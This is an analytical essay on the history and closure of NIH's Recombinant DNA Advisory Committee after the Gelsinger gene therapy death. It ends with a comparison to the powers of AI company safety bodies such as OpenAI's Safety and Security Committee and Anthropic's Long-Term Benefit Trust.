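The NIH Guidelines required investigators to report any serious adverse event to NIH immediately, such as a death or an unplanned hospital stay, even if they thought the treatment had not caused it. Wilson's team reported Gelsinger's death promptly. NIH then requested safety data from about 70 investigators using similar viruses and discovered that many had not been reporting such events.

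California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*, a news digest of the time, counted 691 serious adverse events, 652 of which NIH had never seen. Senator Bill Frist cited the 652 figure at the Senate hearing in February 2000 and called the failure "really inexcusable". *Gene Therapy*, a page from Representative Waxman's office, lists a January 31 letter asking NIH for copies of the 652 reports, which NIH sent nine days later. The usual figure of 652 is therefore sound, and it means investigators had reported only 39 of the events on time.

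All but one of the sources count events, and one person can have several, so 652 is not the number of people gene therapy injured. The exception, the magazine Distillations, describes the 691 cases as volunteers who died or fell ill. Many participants were also already dying of cancer or other diseases. Patterson (2000), testifying for NIH at the Senate hearing, said most of the events came from the underlying disease, other drugs such as chemotherapy, or known side effects such as fever.

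Some of the missing reports were still alarming. Steinbrook describes a cancer trial that a medical center suspended in June 1999 after three of the first six participants died and a seventh became seriously ill. NIH learned of this only after Gelsinger's death. BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999) mentions an investigator who asked NIH and the RAC to treat a death as confidential.

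The government already had most of this information. Raub (2000), testifying for the US health department that May, said a joint NIH and FDA analysis found that investigators had reported the events to the FDA properly and on time. The FDA could act on a report, but the law required it to keep information about experimental drugs confidential, and it generally could not publish the details. Before November 1999 it also had no routine arrangement for passing reports to NIH, so the RAC, which could discuss the risks in public, often did not know about them.

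The RAC had noticed part of this problem before the scandal. At its meeting on September 2 and 3, 1999, two weeks before Gelsinger died, it declared that investigators should not mark adverse event reports as confidential, because local committees and potential participants needed them to make decisions.

Walters told the Senate that reports were missing because researchers had stopped taking the RAC seriously once it lost the authority to approve protocols, according to California Healthline. In a prepared statement for the same hearing, Patterson said that the duty to report had never changed and did not depend on that authority. Both could be right, since researchers may neglect a duty that still applies to them.

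The dates suggest that Walters's explanation is incomplete. The 691 events occurred over about seven years, according to Distillations, and the RAC had approval power for roughly the first five. The number of trials was growing, so many of the events probably happened late in the period. But with only 39 prompt reports in all seven years, investigators were probably already neglecting the rule when the committee could still refuse their trials. NIH could have punished them by cutting off funds, but not without knowing which reports were missing.

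### The repairs of 2000 to 2004

NIH asked a working group of scientists, doctors, ethicists and members of the public what to change, and published its findings in *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000). The group agreed unanimously that no one should join a trial until the RAC had finished reviewing it. Some investigators had treated patients before the RAC discussed their plans, because the FDA had to decide on a trial within 30 days while the RAC met only every three months. The change in October 2000 closed this gap.

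The group could not agree on how to handle reports of adverse events. Some members wanted NIH to stop collecting them because the FDA already received them. The majority thought NIH should continue because it could make the reports public, but wanted experts to interpret the data before release. Three members, including the ethicist Ruth Macklin, wrote in a separate statement that investigators should report every serious event immediately to a central office, which would publish the data as soon as possible without patients' names.

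NIH and the FDA repaired the flow of information in several steps. From December 1999, the FDA notified NIH every week of adverse events and changes to gene therapy protocols. The RAC later formed the Gene Transfer Safety Assessment Board from its members with clinical experience. The Institute of Medicine reports that this board met every three months to examine all serious events that a trial might have caused, along with summaries of more than 400 protocol amendments and annual reports. In March 2004, NIH and the FDA opened a shared database, the Genetic Modification Clinical Research Information System, where investigators could report events and anyone could look up information about trials.

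These were sensible responses to what had gone wrong. The weekly notices gave NIH a second way to learn about changes such as the switch to the hepatic artery, even if investigators forgot to mention them. The safety board could notice similar problems in separate trials, which was difficult for a hospital that saw only its own patients. The system still relied on investigators to report honestly to at least one agency.

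### Was the problem review itself?

The Gelsinger case can support the view that review does not work. The RAC identified an important risk, that people with mild disease had a lot to lose, but approved the trial anyway. The FDA and the review boards at two hospitals also approved it. Having several layers of review may even have made each group more confident that another would catch what it missed, although none of the reviewers has said so.

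The loss of formal power does not explain the RAC's failure in this trial well, though its defenders can argue that it lacked both power and the information it needed. The RAC approved the protocol while it could still refuse, and the investigators abandoned its condition before they treated their first participant in 1997, months before the committee's approval power ended that October. They may have taken the RAC less seriously because the NIH director had already proposed to abolish it.

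The argument about information is much stronger. The RAC decided once, based on a plan and some animal tests. The investigators then changed the route of administration, and the severe liver reactions appeared only when they treated people. The RAC did not have this information, so it could not reconsider its approval.

But better information might not have been enough. The FDA could legally stop the trial and had a rule for when it should pause. By September 1999 it had received 22 formal amendments and more than 50 other messages from the investigators. It learned about the severe reactions in the fourth group later than it should have, but the trial continued even after it knew.

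The RAC was most useful after the death, because it could discuss the case in public. About 450 people attended each of the first two days of its December 1999 meeting. Paul Gelsinger, the patient's father, had defended the doctors until that meeting, where he learned that the treatment had never been shown to work in people. He then decided to sue. The RAC also reviewed data from more than 70 trials of similar viruses and recommended that research continue with greater caution.

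NIH's working group thought the RAC's loss of approval power had probably done some damage. The RAC could no longer set policy by deciding which trials were acceptable, and researchers took this as a sign that its recommendations were unimportant. But when the group pressed RAC members on whether they wanted the power back, they turned out to care more about finishing their review before anyone joined a trial.

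## Whether the committee should have closed

Many of the people who wanted to end the RAC's reviews admired the committee. They argued that a new field needs a special reviewer because nobody yet knows what can go wrong. Once the field matures, they said, that reviewer repeats the regulator's work and keeps patients waiting. Harold Varmus made this case as NIH director in 1996. Francis Collins, a later director, and Scott Gottlieb, the FDA commissioner, made it again in 2018. James Wilson, whose institute had run the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died, agreed with them.

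Critics reply that the RAC also did something the FDA did not, which was to discuss trials in public.

### Varmus's proposal of 1996

The RAC had been giving up work for several years before Varmus tried to abolish it. In 1992 NIH merged the gene therapy subcommittee into the RAC, and later let members review some routine protocols in writing between meetings. In March 1995 the RAC voted to stop reviewing protocols that were not novel, and from July those protocols went straight to the FDA. By then, according to NIH, the RAC had approved 113 protocols and more than 1,000 patients had joined trials around the world, without the harm to public health that people had first feared.

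Varmus also asked an outside panel, led by the biologist Inder Verma, what the RAC should do in future. According to NIH's *Executive Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1995), the panel agreed that the RAC should no longer review every protocol, since the law already required the FDA to do so. But it thought gene therapy still differed from other medicine, because researchers might create new viruses that could spread, or move on to inherited changes and enhancement. It wanted the RAC to keep publicly reviewing unusual protocols, such as those for gene transfer before birth or in healthy volunteers.

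The panel advised against moving the RAC into the FDA because some of the committee's policy work fell outside the agency's mission. It also wanted the FDA to lift much of the secrecy around gene therapy data, as it had already done for HIV treatments. This was good advice, since FDA secrecy was one reason the RAC did not learn about many adverse events before 1999.

Varmus accepted most of the panel's ideas but did not want the RAC to carry them out. In July 1996 he proposed to replace the 25-member committee with an advisory committee of six to ten people. NIH would also hold three or four public conferences a year, each on a single issue in gene therapy, and keep its public database of trials.

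He had better reasons than saving time. When the RAC began reviewing gene therapy trials, NIH was the only agency with much expertise in the field, but the FDA had since set up its own gene therapy division. NIH also had no statutory power to regulate, and in 1991 it had left oversight of environmental releases of altered organisms to the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency.

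Varmus also worried that people might mistake the RAC's approval for an endorsement of the science. The RAC judged protocols mainly on safety, and some early trials had poor designs and too little laboratory research behind them. At a conference, scientists could criticize a whole line of research without having to approve or reject anything.

His evidence about the RAC's workload was less convincing. Since July 1995 only six of 36 protocols had needed RAC review, and five of those had entered the system before the rules changed. NIH had canceled two meetings in 1996 because there were no novel protocols to discuss. But NIH had only just exempted most protocols from review, so a light workload was the intended result.

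NIH counted 61 public comments that addressed abolishing the RAC, of which 41 opposed abolition. Comments on ending its approval power were almost evenly split, with 23 in favor and 24 against.

**Comments on the 1996 proposal, by group**

| Group | Abolish the RAC: for and against | End its approval power: for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 8 and 4 | 11 and 0 |
| Universities | 5 and 15 | 7 and 7 |
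| Current and former RAC members | 3 and 10 | 4 and 5 |
| Private citizens | 4 and 6 | 2 and 7 |
| Ethicists | 1 and 5 | 2 and 4 |
| Patient groups | 0 and 6 | 0 and 2 |
| Consumer groups | 0 and 4 | 0 and 4 |

The group figures add up to more than NIH's totals, perhaps because some letters had several signatures, but the split between companies and patient groups is still clear. Companies unanimously wanted to end the RAC's approval power. According to the trade publication BioWorld, Carl Feldbaum, president of the Biotechnology Industry Organization, had supported abolition because companies faced two sets of regulatory requirements where one would do. Every patient group that took a position wanted to keep the RAC, even though patients stood to gain the most from faster trials.

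Varmus gave way in November. BioCentury's *RAC advocates win a compromise* attributes this to pressure from Congress and bioethics advocates. Commenters had also warned that a new committee would lack the RAC's reputation and might struggle to attract good members. The RAC depended on that reputation because no statute protected it. Its reputation was enough to keep the committee open, but the RAC lost its approval power.

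When the RAC accepted the compromise in December, BioWorld reported that some people feared a committee without approval power would be useless. Opponents had warned in their comments that the FDA could ignore the RAC's advice.

The members tried to keep control over which protocols they discussed. They voted 16 to 0 to recommend that any three members could call for a full public discussion, whereas Varmus had proposed requiring a majority. They also wanted the NIH director and the FDA to be able to request one. NIH accepted these recommendations when it ended the committee's approval power in October 1997. After that, the RAC's main power was to choose a trial and make the investigators explain it in public.

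### The Institute of Medicine's report

By 2012 the RAC was receiving 50 to 100 protocols a year and discussing about a fifth of them at its public meetings, according to a news item republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a nonprofit that follows genetic technologies. Investigators had to send a thick application for every trial. NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether this extra review was still worthwhile.

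The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) recommended keeping the RAC but using it much less. The panel reasoned that a review which brings no benefit is only a burden, and that the RAC's reviews of individual protocols now helped only in special circumstances. It proposed that a protocol should go to public review only if the FDA and the local committees could not review it adequately and at least one of the following was true:

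- The trial would use a vector (the virus or other carrier that delivers the gene), genetic material or delivery method for the first time in people.
- The evidence of safety came from a new kind of preclinical model, such as a new animal model, whose value nobody had confirmed.
- The treatment might have toxic effects that were not widely known, so that other reviewers would find it hard to assess.

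The NIH director could also select protocols that raised serious social or ethical concerns. But a trial would not count as novel merely because it involved a new disease, a vulnerable group such as children, or the first attempt to enhance a healthy trait. The panel thought other agencies could handle these matters, or NIH could discuss them more generally.

The panel also recommended that the NIH director select the protocols for review, in consultation with the local committees. It objected that the RAC had become a "self-perpetuating body" because the RAC both chose the trials and reviewed them. This is a fair concern, since members of any committee may find reasons to keep it busy. But the change meant that the people with the most experience of gene therapy review could no longer insist on discussing a trial that worried them.

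The panel pointed to Britain, where other review groups had taken over most of the work of a similar committee. Drug developers there reported that review had become more efficient without affecting patient safety. They benefited from faster review, so their testimony is weak evidence about safety.

The panel recognized that some local committees lacked the expertise to review gene therapy. It wanted NIH to tell them about earlier RAC reviews and expected them to use the public database that NIH and the FDA had opened in 2004. It therefore recommended that NIH continue to register every gene transfer trial. To reduce paperwork, investigators could register by sending NIH the application they had already prepared for the FDA.

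In May 2014, Collins accepted the recommendations on RAC review. In a statement published by NIH (2014), he promised to use his power to select protocols if there was any doubt about a trial's safety. The new rules took effect in April 2016.

### From 20 percent to 1 percent

The share of protocols that the RAC reviewed in public fell sharply after the 2016 change.

**Share of human gene transfer protocols sent to the RAC for full review**

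| Period | How protocols were chosen | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | All protocols went to the RAC, apart from some for individual patients | Nearly 100 percent |
| July 1995 to July 1996 | Only novel protocols went to the RAC | 6 of 36, or 17 percent |
| About 2012 | RAC members selected protocols | About 20 percent |
| 2016 to 2018 | A local committee asked and NIH agreed, or the NIH director chose | 3 of 275, or about 1 percent |

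The last figure comes from *FDA, NIH Look to Streamline Oversight of Gene Therapies* (Mezher, 2018), a report on the plan to end the RAC's reviews. The figure seems to show that very few trials still needed special attention. Gene therapy had matured, and many new trials used vectors that researchers already knew well.

But the science probably did not change fast enough to explain most of the fall from 20 percent to 1 percent. The Institute of Medicine tested its criteria on three of the last ten protocols the RAC had chosen for public review. In one, doctors would inject a virus carrying a new gene into the spinal fluid of children with a fatal nerve disease. The panel said this trial would still go to public review. It thought another, which used a virus that could multiply inside brain tumors, might also qualify.

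If even a third of the RAC's usual choices had met the criteria, about 7 percent of all protocols would have gone to public review. This estimate is rough, because the panel picked the three cases as illustrations and they may not have been typical. Still, it suggests that the new way of choosing protocols, as well as the stricter criteria, reduced the number of public reviews. Local committees had reason not to ask for help, because asking meant accepting a delay and admitting that they could not review the trial adequately by themselves.

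One commenter on the plan to end the RAC's reviews suggested that its members might have reviewed more protocols if they had been allowed to choose. NIH summarized this objection in its final rule but did not answer it directly. The 1 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that the RAC was no longer needed. In 1996, Varmus had made a similar argument for abolishing the RAC, citing its light workload after NIH changed the rules to send it fewer protocols.

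The RAC could still do useful work when an important protocol reached it. In June 2016 it publicly reviewed the first trial of immune cells edited with CRISPR, a new tool for changing DNA at a chosen place. The Institute of Medicine had wanted to keep the committee for exceptional cases like this one. *Gene-therapy trials must proceed with caution* (2016), a Nature editorial republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, reports that members also discussed the lessons of Gelsinger's death at a meeting that month.

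### Collins and Gottlieb's case for closure

In August 2018 Collins and Gottlieb proposed to end all of the RAC's reviews. The FDA had approved the first three gene therapies the year before, so the field was starting to produce ordinary medicines. Investigators still had to send protocols, amendments, annual reports and reports of serious adverse events to two agencies. MDedge's *Feds aim to streamline gene therapy oversight* quotes Collins and Gottlieb as saying that such overlaps "affect no other field in biomedical research". Collins later said the duplication had frustrated investigators, "who thought they had double jeopardy", according to Pink Sheet's *NIH Eyes Expansion Of US FDA Partnerships To Gene Therapy*.

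Wilson and his collaborators had presented ten protocols or other matters to the RAC, and he found that its public advice sometimes conflicted with the FDA's confidential advice. FDA staff attended the meetings, but the law prevented them from discussing what they had already told him. Wilson wrote that there was no easy way to resolve these differences, so trials started late. In the Gelsinger trial, for example, the RAC and the FDA favored different ways of delivering the virus.

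However, Wilson also thought closing the RAC would cause a real loss. Researchers often use the same kind of virus to treat different diseases, so liver damage in one trial can warn others using it. The RAC's rules made early results public while other researchers could still act on them. The FDA could not publish these data, and companies, which were doing a growing share of the research, often released only incomplete results in press releases or earnings reports.

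Wilson supported closure anyway and hoped that companies would share their data voluntarily. He had just explained how little they disclosed, which makes that hope less convincing. His warning about the data is more persuasive because he had an interest in faster review.

Collins and Gottlieb had a good case against making investigators file the same information twice. But NIH could have solved that problem by adopting the Institute of Medicine's suggestion that investigators send the same application to NIH and the FDA. It did not have to stop registering trials or let the public database go out of date. The proposal went well beyond what the Institute had recommended.

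### The 43 comments

NIH received 43 comments on the proposal, and few supported or opposed all of it. Most of the favorable ones agreed that investigators should no longer have to register protocols with NIH or report to it on safety. In the published comments (NIH, 2018), some of the people who knew the system best worried about the details.

David Emery, who had led biosafety committees for more than 300 institutions that ran gene therapy trials, agreed that the RAC no longer needed to assess the safety of trials. The proposal referred researchers to ClinicalTrials.gov, the government's general register of medical trials, but Emery explained that it could not replace the old database because it did not require investigators to identify a trial as gene transfer or to name the gene and vector they would use. A local committee therefore could not reliably find earlier trials of the same vector,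 which it needed to judge a new one.

NIH replied that ClinicalTrials.gov held "some useful data" and that no other kind of clinical research had a database as detailed as the old one. This was true, but NIH did not answer Wilson's point that gene therapy researchers can learn an unusual amount from one another's trials.

Another commenter, James Trout, thought many local committees would struggle without the RAC. NIH had said the number of registered biosafety committees had risen by 59 percent in ten years, and Trout wrote that most of them reviewed gene therapy trials. In many hospitals, pharmacists and nurses had little experience with biosafety and handled gene therapy products much like chemotherapy drugs. Trout also complained that NIH was making a second large change before anyone could evaluate the 2016 one.

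NIH said that local institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) had always been responsible for biosafety and could bring in outside experts. It added that claiming they could not do this without the RAC "undermines the authority of the IBC". But a committee with full authority to review a trial may still lack the knowledge to do it well.

There was also evidence that routine trials no longer needed so much attention. Evan Anderson, a doctor at Emory University, reported that his biosafety committee was spending more and more time on CAR-T trials, in which doctors alter a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer. He thought these trials posed little risk of infection to patients or staff and wanted a standard procedure that would spare the committee a full review.

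Paul Gelsinger opposed the proposal because he did not trust the FDA to act alone. He wrote that the agency already had data that should have stopped the trial at a tenth of the dose his son Jesse received. He argued that a second level of oversight might have saved Jesse, but the RAC had not been given the information it needed. His account supports better data sharing more clearly than it supports a second approval.

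NIH changed only minor parts of the proposal. For instance, it clarified that local committees could keep overseeing a trial after the last dose, as Emery and others had asked, because participants may still be shedding a virus. The final rule ended the RAC's reviews on April 26, 2019, and NIH stopped updating the public database.

### What public review added

The RAC was the only national body that reviewed individual trials in public. *Human Gene Transfer Research*, an encyclopedia article, contrasts it with the FDA, whose review was "public" only in the sense that the government carried it out. The difference also affected what reviewers could discuss. In 1996, some defenders of the RAC's approval power pointed out that the FDA did not routinely consider moral and ethical questions when deciding whether to allow a trial.

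Public review also had practical uses. Several commenters in 2018 said that local committees learned how to assess similar trials from the RAC's discussions. Wilson recalled that patients and their families spoke at the meetings, which reminded everyone why the research mattered. But he also described the meetings as theatrical and sometimes contentious, and many reporters attended, so investigators who wanted a quick decision had good reason to dislike the process.

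In *Sunset on the RAC*, the bioethicists Kahn and Mastroianni called the 2018 proposal a significant departure from more than 40 years of special national oversight. The case for the change was strong for routine trials, because the FDA already reviewed them and the RAC could add little. It was weaker for new kinds of trial, because neither the FDA nor the local committees had much experience with them and they raised questions the FDA was not supposed to answer.

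### Cargill's argument from animal transplants

In *Balancing Progress and Precautions with Emerging Biotechnologies* (2026), the bioethicist Stephanie Solomon Cargill considers the 2019 changes in relation to xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs, cells or tissue into people. Surgeons have recently used organs from genetically altered pigs. Cargill argues that NIH removed three national mechanisms in 2019, for guidance, monitoring and review, and that this has left new technologies without adequate ethical oversight.

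Xenotransplantation suits her argument because it can endanger people who never agreed to take part. An animal organ could carry an infection that spreads from the patient to relatives or hospital staff. Review boards concentrate on the participants, and a hospital's committees may have little experience of such risks. The FDA has published guidance on the safety of these transplants, but it has no power to settle questions about values.

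According to Finch and Gostin, Cargill had two main complaints about NExTRAC, the RAC's successor. NExTRAC was supposed to look ahead for technologies that needed public discussion, but it did not take up xenotransplantation, which she thought met its criteria. It also did not give local committees the expert support that the RAC had provided. She wanted a standing national body to do this work. She preferred guidelines to regulations, which she thought were too inflexible for a technology whose risks were still uncertain.

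In their reply, Finch and Gostin partly defend NExTRAC. Its members had named xenotransplantation as a possible topic at their first meeting, in December 2019. A year later they published a framework for choosing topics, in which they warned that more technologies would qualify than they could discuss. Finch and Gostin suggest that the committee might have reached xenotransplantation if it had stayed open, but they agree with Cargill that it lacked the resources and structure for continuous work.

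Gostin and Finch also agree that a standing national review would spare local committees some of the work of finding experts on social and ethical risks, even though Gostin chaired the Institute of Medicine panel that recommended limiting the RAC's reviews. They still think existing regulators can handle most gene therapy trials. But they want public discussion of new biotechnologies to continue, and they point out that a purely advisory body is unlikely to slow anyone down.

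Cargill's example shows what was missing after 2019 more clearly than it shows what the RAC would have done. The RAC reviewed the transfer of genes into people, and it might not have considered animal transplants part of its job. Her case is therefore strongest as an argument for a national committee with a broader role than the RAC's, which is what NIH had said NExTRAC would be.

### The end of NExTRAC

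NExTRAC could have up to 25 voting members and was supposed to meet about twice a year. Its charter estimated the annual cost at about $421,000, including staff time. NIH lists four reports by the committee:

- a framework for choosing topics, in 2020;
- a report on gene drives in 2021, which led NIH to revise the Guidelines;
- a report on data science and new technology, in 2023;
- a report on involving the public in clinical research, in 2025.

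Gene drives are genetic changes designed to spread through a whole population, for instance to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria. They raise broad ecological and ethical questions that nobody can settle by reviewing one trial at a time, so NExTRAC's report on them is the best evidence that the committee had a useful role. Under its charter, the committee dealt with subjects NIH asked about, so NIH may deserve more of the blame than the members for leaving out xenotransplantation.

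The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced the closure to members by email in May 2025, as part of a wider effort to make the government more efficient. At the last meeting, that September, members presented their plan for involving the public in clinical research, which they had worked on for two years. Bhattacharya praised it for addressing one of his priorities, rebuilding public trust, according to a STAT article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He also said that public discussion would continue through "alternative avenues", but Finch and Gostin found it unclear what those would be.

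Some people had foreseen that NExTRAC would be easier to close than the RAC. In 2018 several commenters asked NIH to keep the RAC's duties in the NIH Guidelines, because they thought the Guidelines protected the committee's main functions better than a charter would. NIH replied that agencies normally describe the work of such committees in charters. It removed the RAC's duties from the Guidelines and gave NExTRAC a charter that would expire after two years unless NIH renewed it.

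Later events support the commenters. An NIH official signed a renewal of the committee's charter on September 4, 2025, and NIH filed it on September 24, five days before the committee's last meeting. NIH may have needed the renewal to hold that meeting. The renewed charter runs until September 2027, but the committee could meet only if a government employee called or approved the meeting, so the renewal could not keep the committee operating.

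By contrast, NIH had to publish its plans and ask for comments before it could take the RAC out of the Guidelines. In 1996 the comments helped save the committee. In 2018 and 2019 they did not, but the process took eight months and NIH had to explain its decision in public. The comment requirement gave the RAC's supporters time to object but no power to stop a director who was determined to go ahead.

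### The draft policy to replace the Guidelines

NIH now plans to replace the Guidelines as well. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published on August 19, contains a draft policy that would cover laboratory research on a much wider range of biological hazards, including some toxins and natural germs that cause human disease, as well as genetically altered cells and viruses. The policy would not cover genetically altered plants, which the Guidelines now cover.

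Like the Guidelines, the policy would be a condition of funding, but any NIH funding would bring all of an institution's relevant research under it, even if none of the money was for recombinant DNA work. Companies and other institutions without NIH money would still only be encouraged to comply.

Local biosafety committees would become more important and more open. They would have to post their meeting minutes online, and institutions would have to publish accident reports. NIH would encourage committees to open their meetings to the public, but would not require it. This would restore some of the openness lost with the RAC, although people would have to search many institutions' websites for the information.

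The draft would also reduce the review of gene therapy trials. Biosafety committees must currently approve every trial that puts recombinant DNA into people. Under the draft, they would have to approve only trials with certain risks, for instance if the product could multiply, leave the participant's body or insert itself into the participant's DNA (NIH, 2026). The draft would also let a single member approve some kinds of low-risk laboratory research on the committee's behalf, which the current Guidelines do not allow.

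NIH accepted comments on the draft until October 19, 2026. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, and the Guidelines remain in force until the new policy replaces them.

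## The view that AI company safety committees can hold real power

The RAC was easy to weaken because its powers came mostly from the NIH Guidelines, which the NIH director could rewrite. A safety committee at an AI company is usually in a weaker position, since the company that created it can abolish it. People who think such a committee can still hold real power want its rights written into documents that managers cannot change alone, such as a corporate charter or an agreement with a state government. A chief executive who wanted to ignore the committee's refusal would then have to violate a binding document or persuade someone outside management to change it.

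The best example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which could only give advice when it began in May 2024. By the end of October 2025 it had the right to halt releases, under an agreement that OpenAI cannot end without California's consent.

### From advice to a right to halt releases

OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024, shortly after the company began training a new flagship model. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. Four directors led it, including Sam Altman, who as chief executive also managed the work he was helping to oversee. Five senior technical employees also belonged to it, including the chief scientist and the head of security.

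That September the SSC became an independent committee of the board, without Altman. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee could delay a release "along with the full board", wording that left it unclear whether the committee could do so alone. The board had set out the committee's powers in a resolution, and could presumably have revoked them with another.

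The stronger protection came from outside the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that later set up and controlled a business. In December 2024 it proposed to let the business run itself and leave the nonprofit to fund work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, so OpenAI needed assurance that they would not sue to stop the plan. This gave them a strong bargaining position, and in 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

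In October both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had campaigned against the original proposal, counts 20 concessions the attorneys general obtained in return. The coalition still opposed the restructuring as a whole but thought the SSC's approval rights were the most important improvement.

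### What the agreements protect

The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) covers the committee's main rights:

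- **Halting releases:** The SSC can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even when a model meets the company's own standards for release.
- **Approving decisions:** The nonprofit and the company must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security.
- **Putting the mission first:** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
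- **Getting information:** The SSC's chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information as the directors.

The right to halt a release that meets the company's standards is especially valuable because managers could otherwise get around the committee by writing a lenient safety framework. Directors can also use the rule about the mission as a legal answer to investors who complain that a delay is costing them money. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, so it has already used some of its power.

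The SSC's power before a release is less clear. The agreement lets it oversee how OpenAI develops models, but explicitly mentions halting only their release. A model can be dangerous while the company is still training or testing it, so it matters whether the approval right covers those stages. Not For Private Gain (2026) complained that OpenAI had published neither the contract nor its interpretation of "safety and security". The 2024 resolution, which also defines the committee's authority, is not public either.

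### Whom the members answer to

The SSC's members are directors of the nonprofit, so they owe their legal duties to its mission and to the public it serves. The company's shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in a year. That power does not cover the nonprofit's board, so investors cannot use it to remove a committee member who halts a release.

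However, when the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The other SSC members had to consider shareholders' interests in most business decisions but ignore them in safety decisions. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles separate. The nonprofit also owned about 26 percent of the company and had a right to more shares if the share price rose at least tenfold within 15 years, so a committee member might believe that a quick release would raise more money for charity.

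The attorneys general partly addressed this problem by requiring OpenAI to have, within a year, a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models. He kept his government post but agreed to stay out of all its work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations.

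Christiano's appointment gave the committee a member who could question technical claims and was openly worried about the risks of AI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior and results they could verify.

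### Who could enforce the agreements

If OpenAI breaks the California agreement, California's attorney general can take the company to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the intended beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings said her office was "not shy" about going to court.

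Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also intervene if the SSC itself, for commercial reasons, failed to stop a dangerous model. Their oversight would then hold the committee accountable for being too lenient, as well as protect it from managers. The RAC had no comparable outside enforcer to defend it when NIH decided to end its reviews.

The protection still has gaps. OpenAI must notify California before it makes a material change to the SSC's authority, but it does not need the state's permission. Taking away the power to halt releases would probably break the agreement, which commits OpenAI to preserving that power. A smaller change, such as a narrower definition of the decisions that need approval, might require only notice. The nonprofit's board could also give up the special shares through which it controls the company, though the attorney general would get at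 least 21 days' notice of a change of control.

A state official would also have to find out that something was wrong. The agreement requires members of a different nonprofit committee to be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior company executives to be available every quarter, but it does not require the SSC to meet them. The attorney general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to examine a change of control or of the company's mission, but this provision does not cover the SSC's decisions about models.

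A legal right also does not guarantee that people will accept its use. OpenAI's board had the right to fire Altman and did so in November 2023, but he was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, protects its mission less directly, through an independent trust that elects most of the company's directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees and rules meant to keep them from having a financial interest in the company.

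Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T shares, which give it no part of the profits but let it elect and remove certain directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust could at first elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise to three. It now elects four of the board's seven directors.

The Swiss magazine Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but the trust's known powers mostly work through the directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask their directors to vote against the action, and replace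 any who refused. This is a serious power, but it takes longer to use than the SSC's right to halt a release, and the trust does not routinely review models.

Anthropic's directors also have more freedom to consider money than OpenAI's, who may not weigh the cost to shareholders in a safety decision. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A director elected by the trust could therefore lawfully decide that a delay would cost shareholders too much.

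The trust also needs to fill its seats to have a majority. In early October 2026, according to loops, one of its four board seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May. The trust and the other shareholders had each chosen three of the remaining directors. If those six directors split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break the tie.

### What Anthropic's share sale changed

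Anthropic went public in November 2026. Going public can give new investors the votes to replace directors who put safety ahead of profit, but Anthropic's new charter largely prevents this. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust still elects four of the seven directors, although one of those seats requires an additional approval. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google owns 13.4 percent, but their shares carry no vote on general matters.

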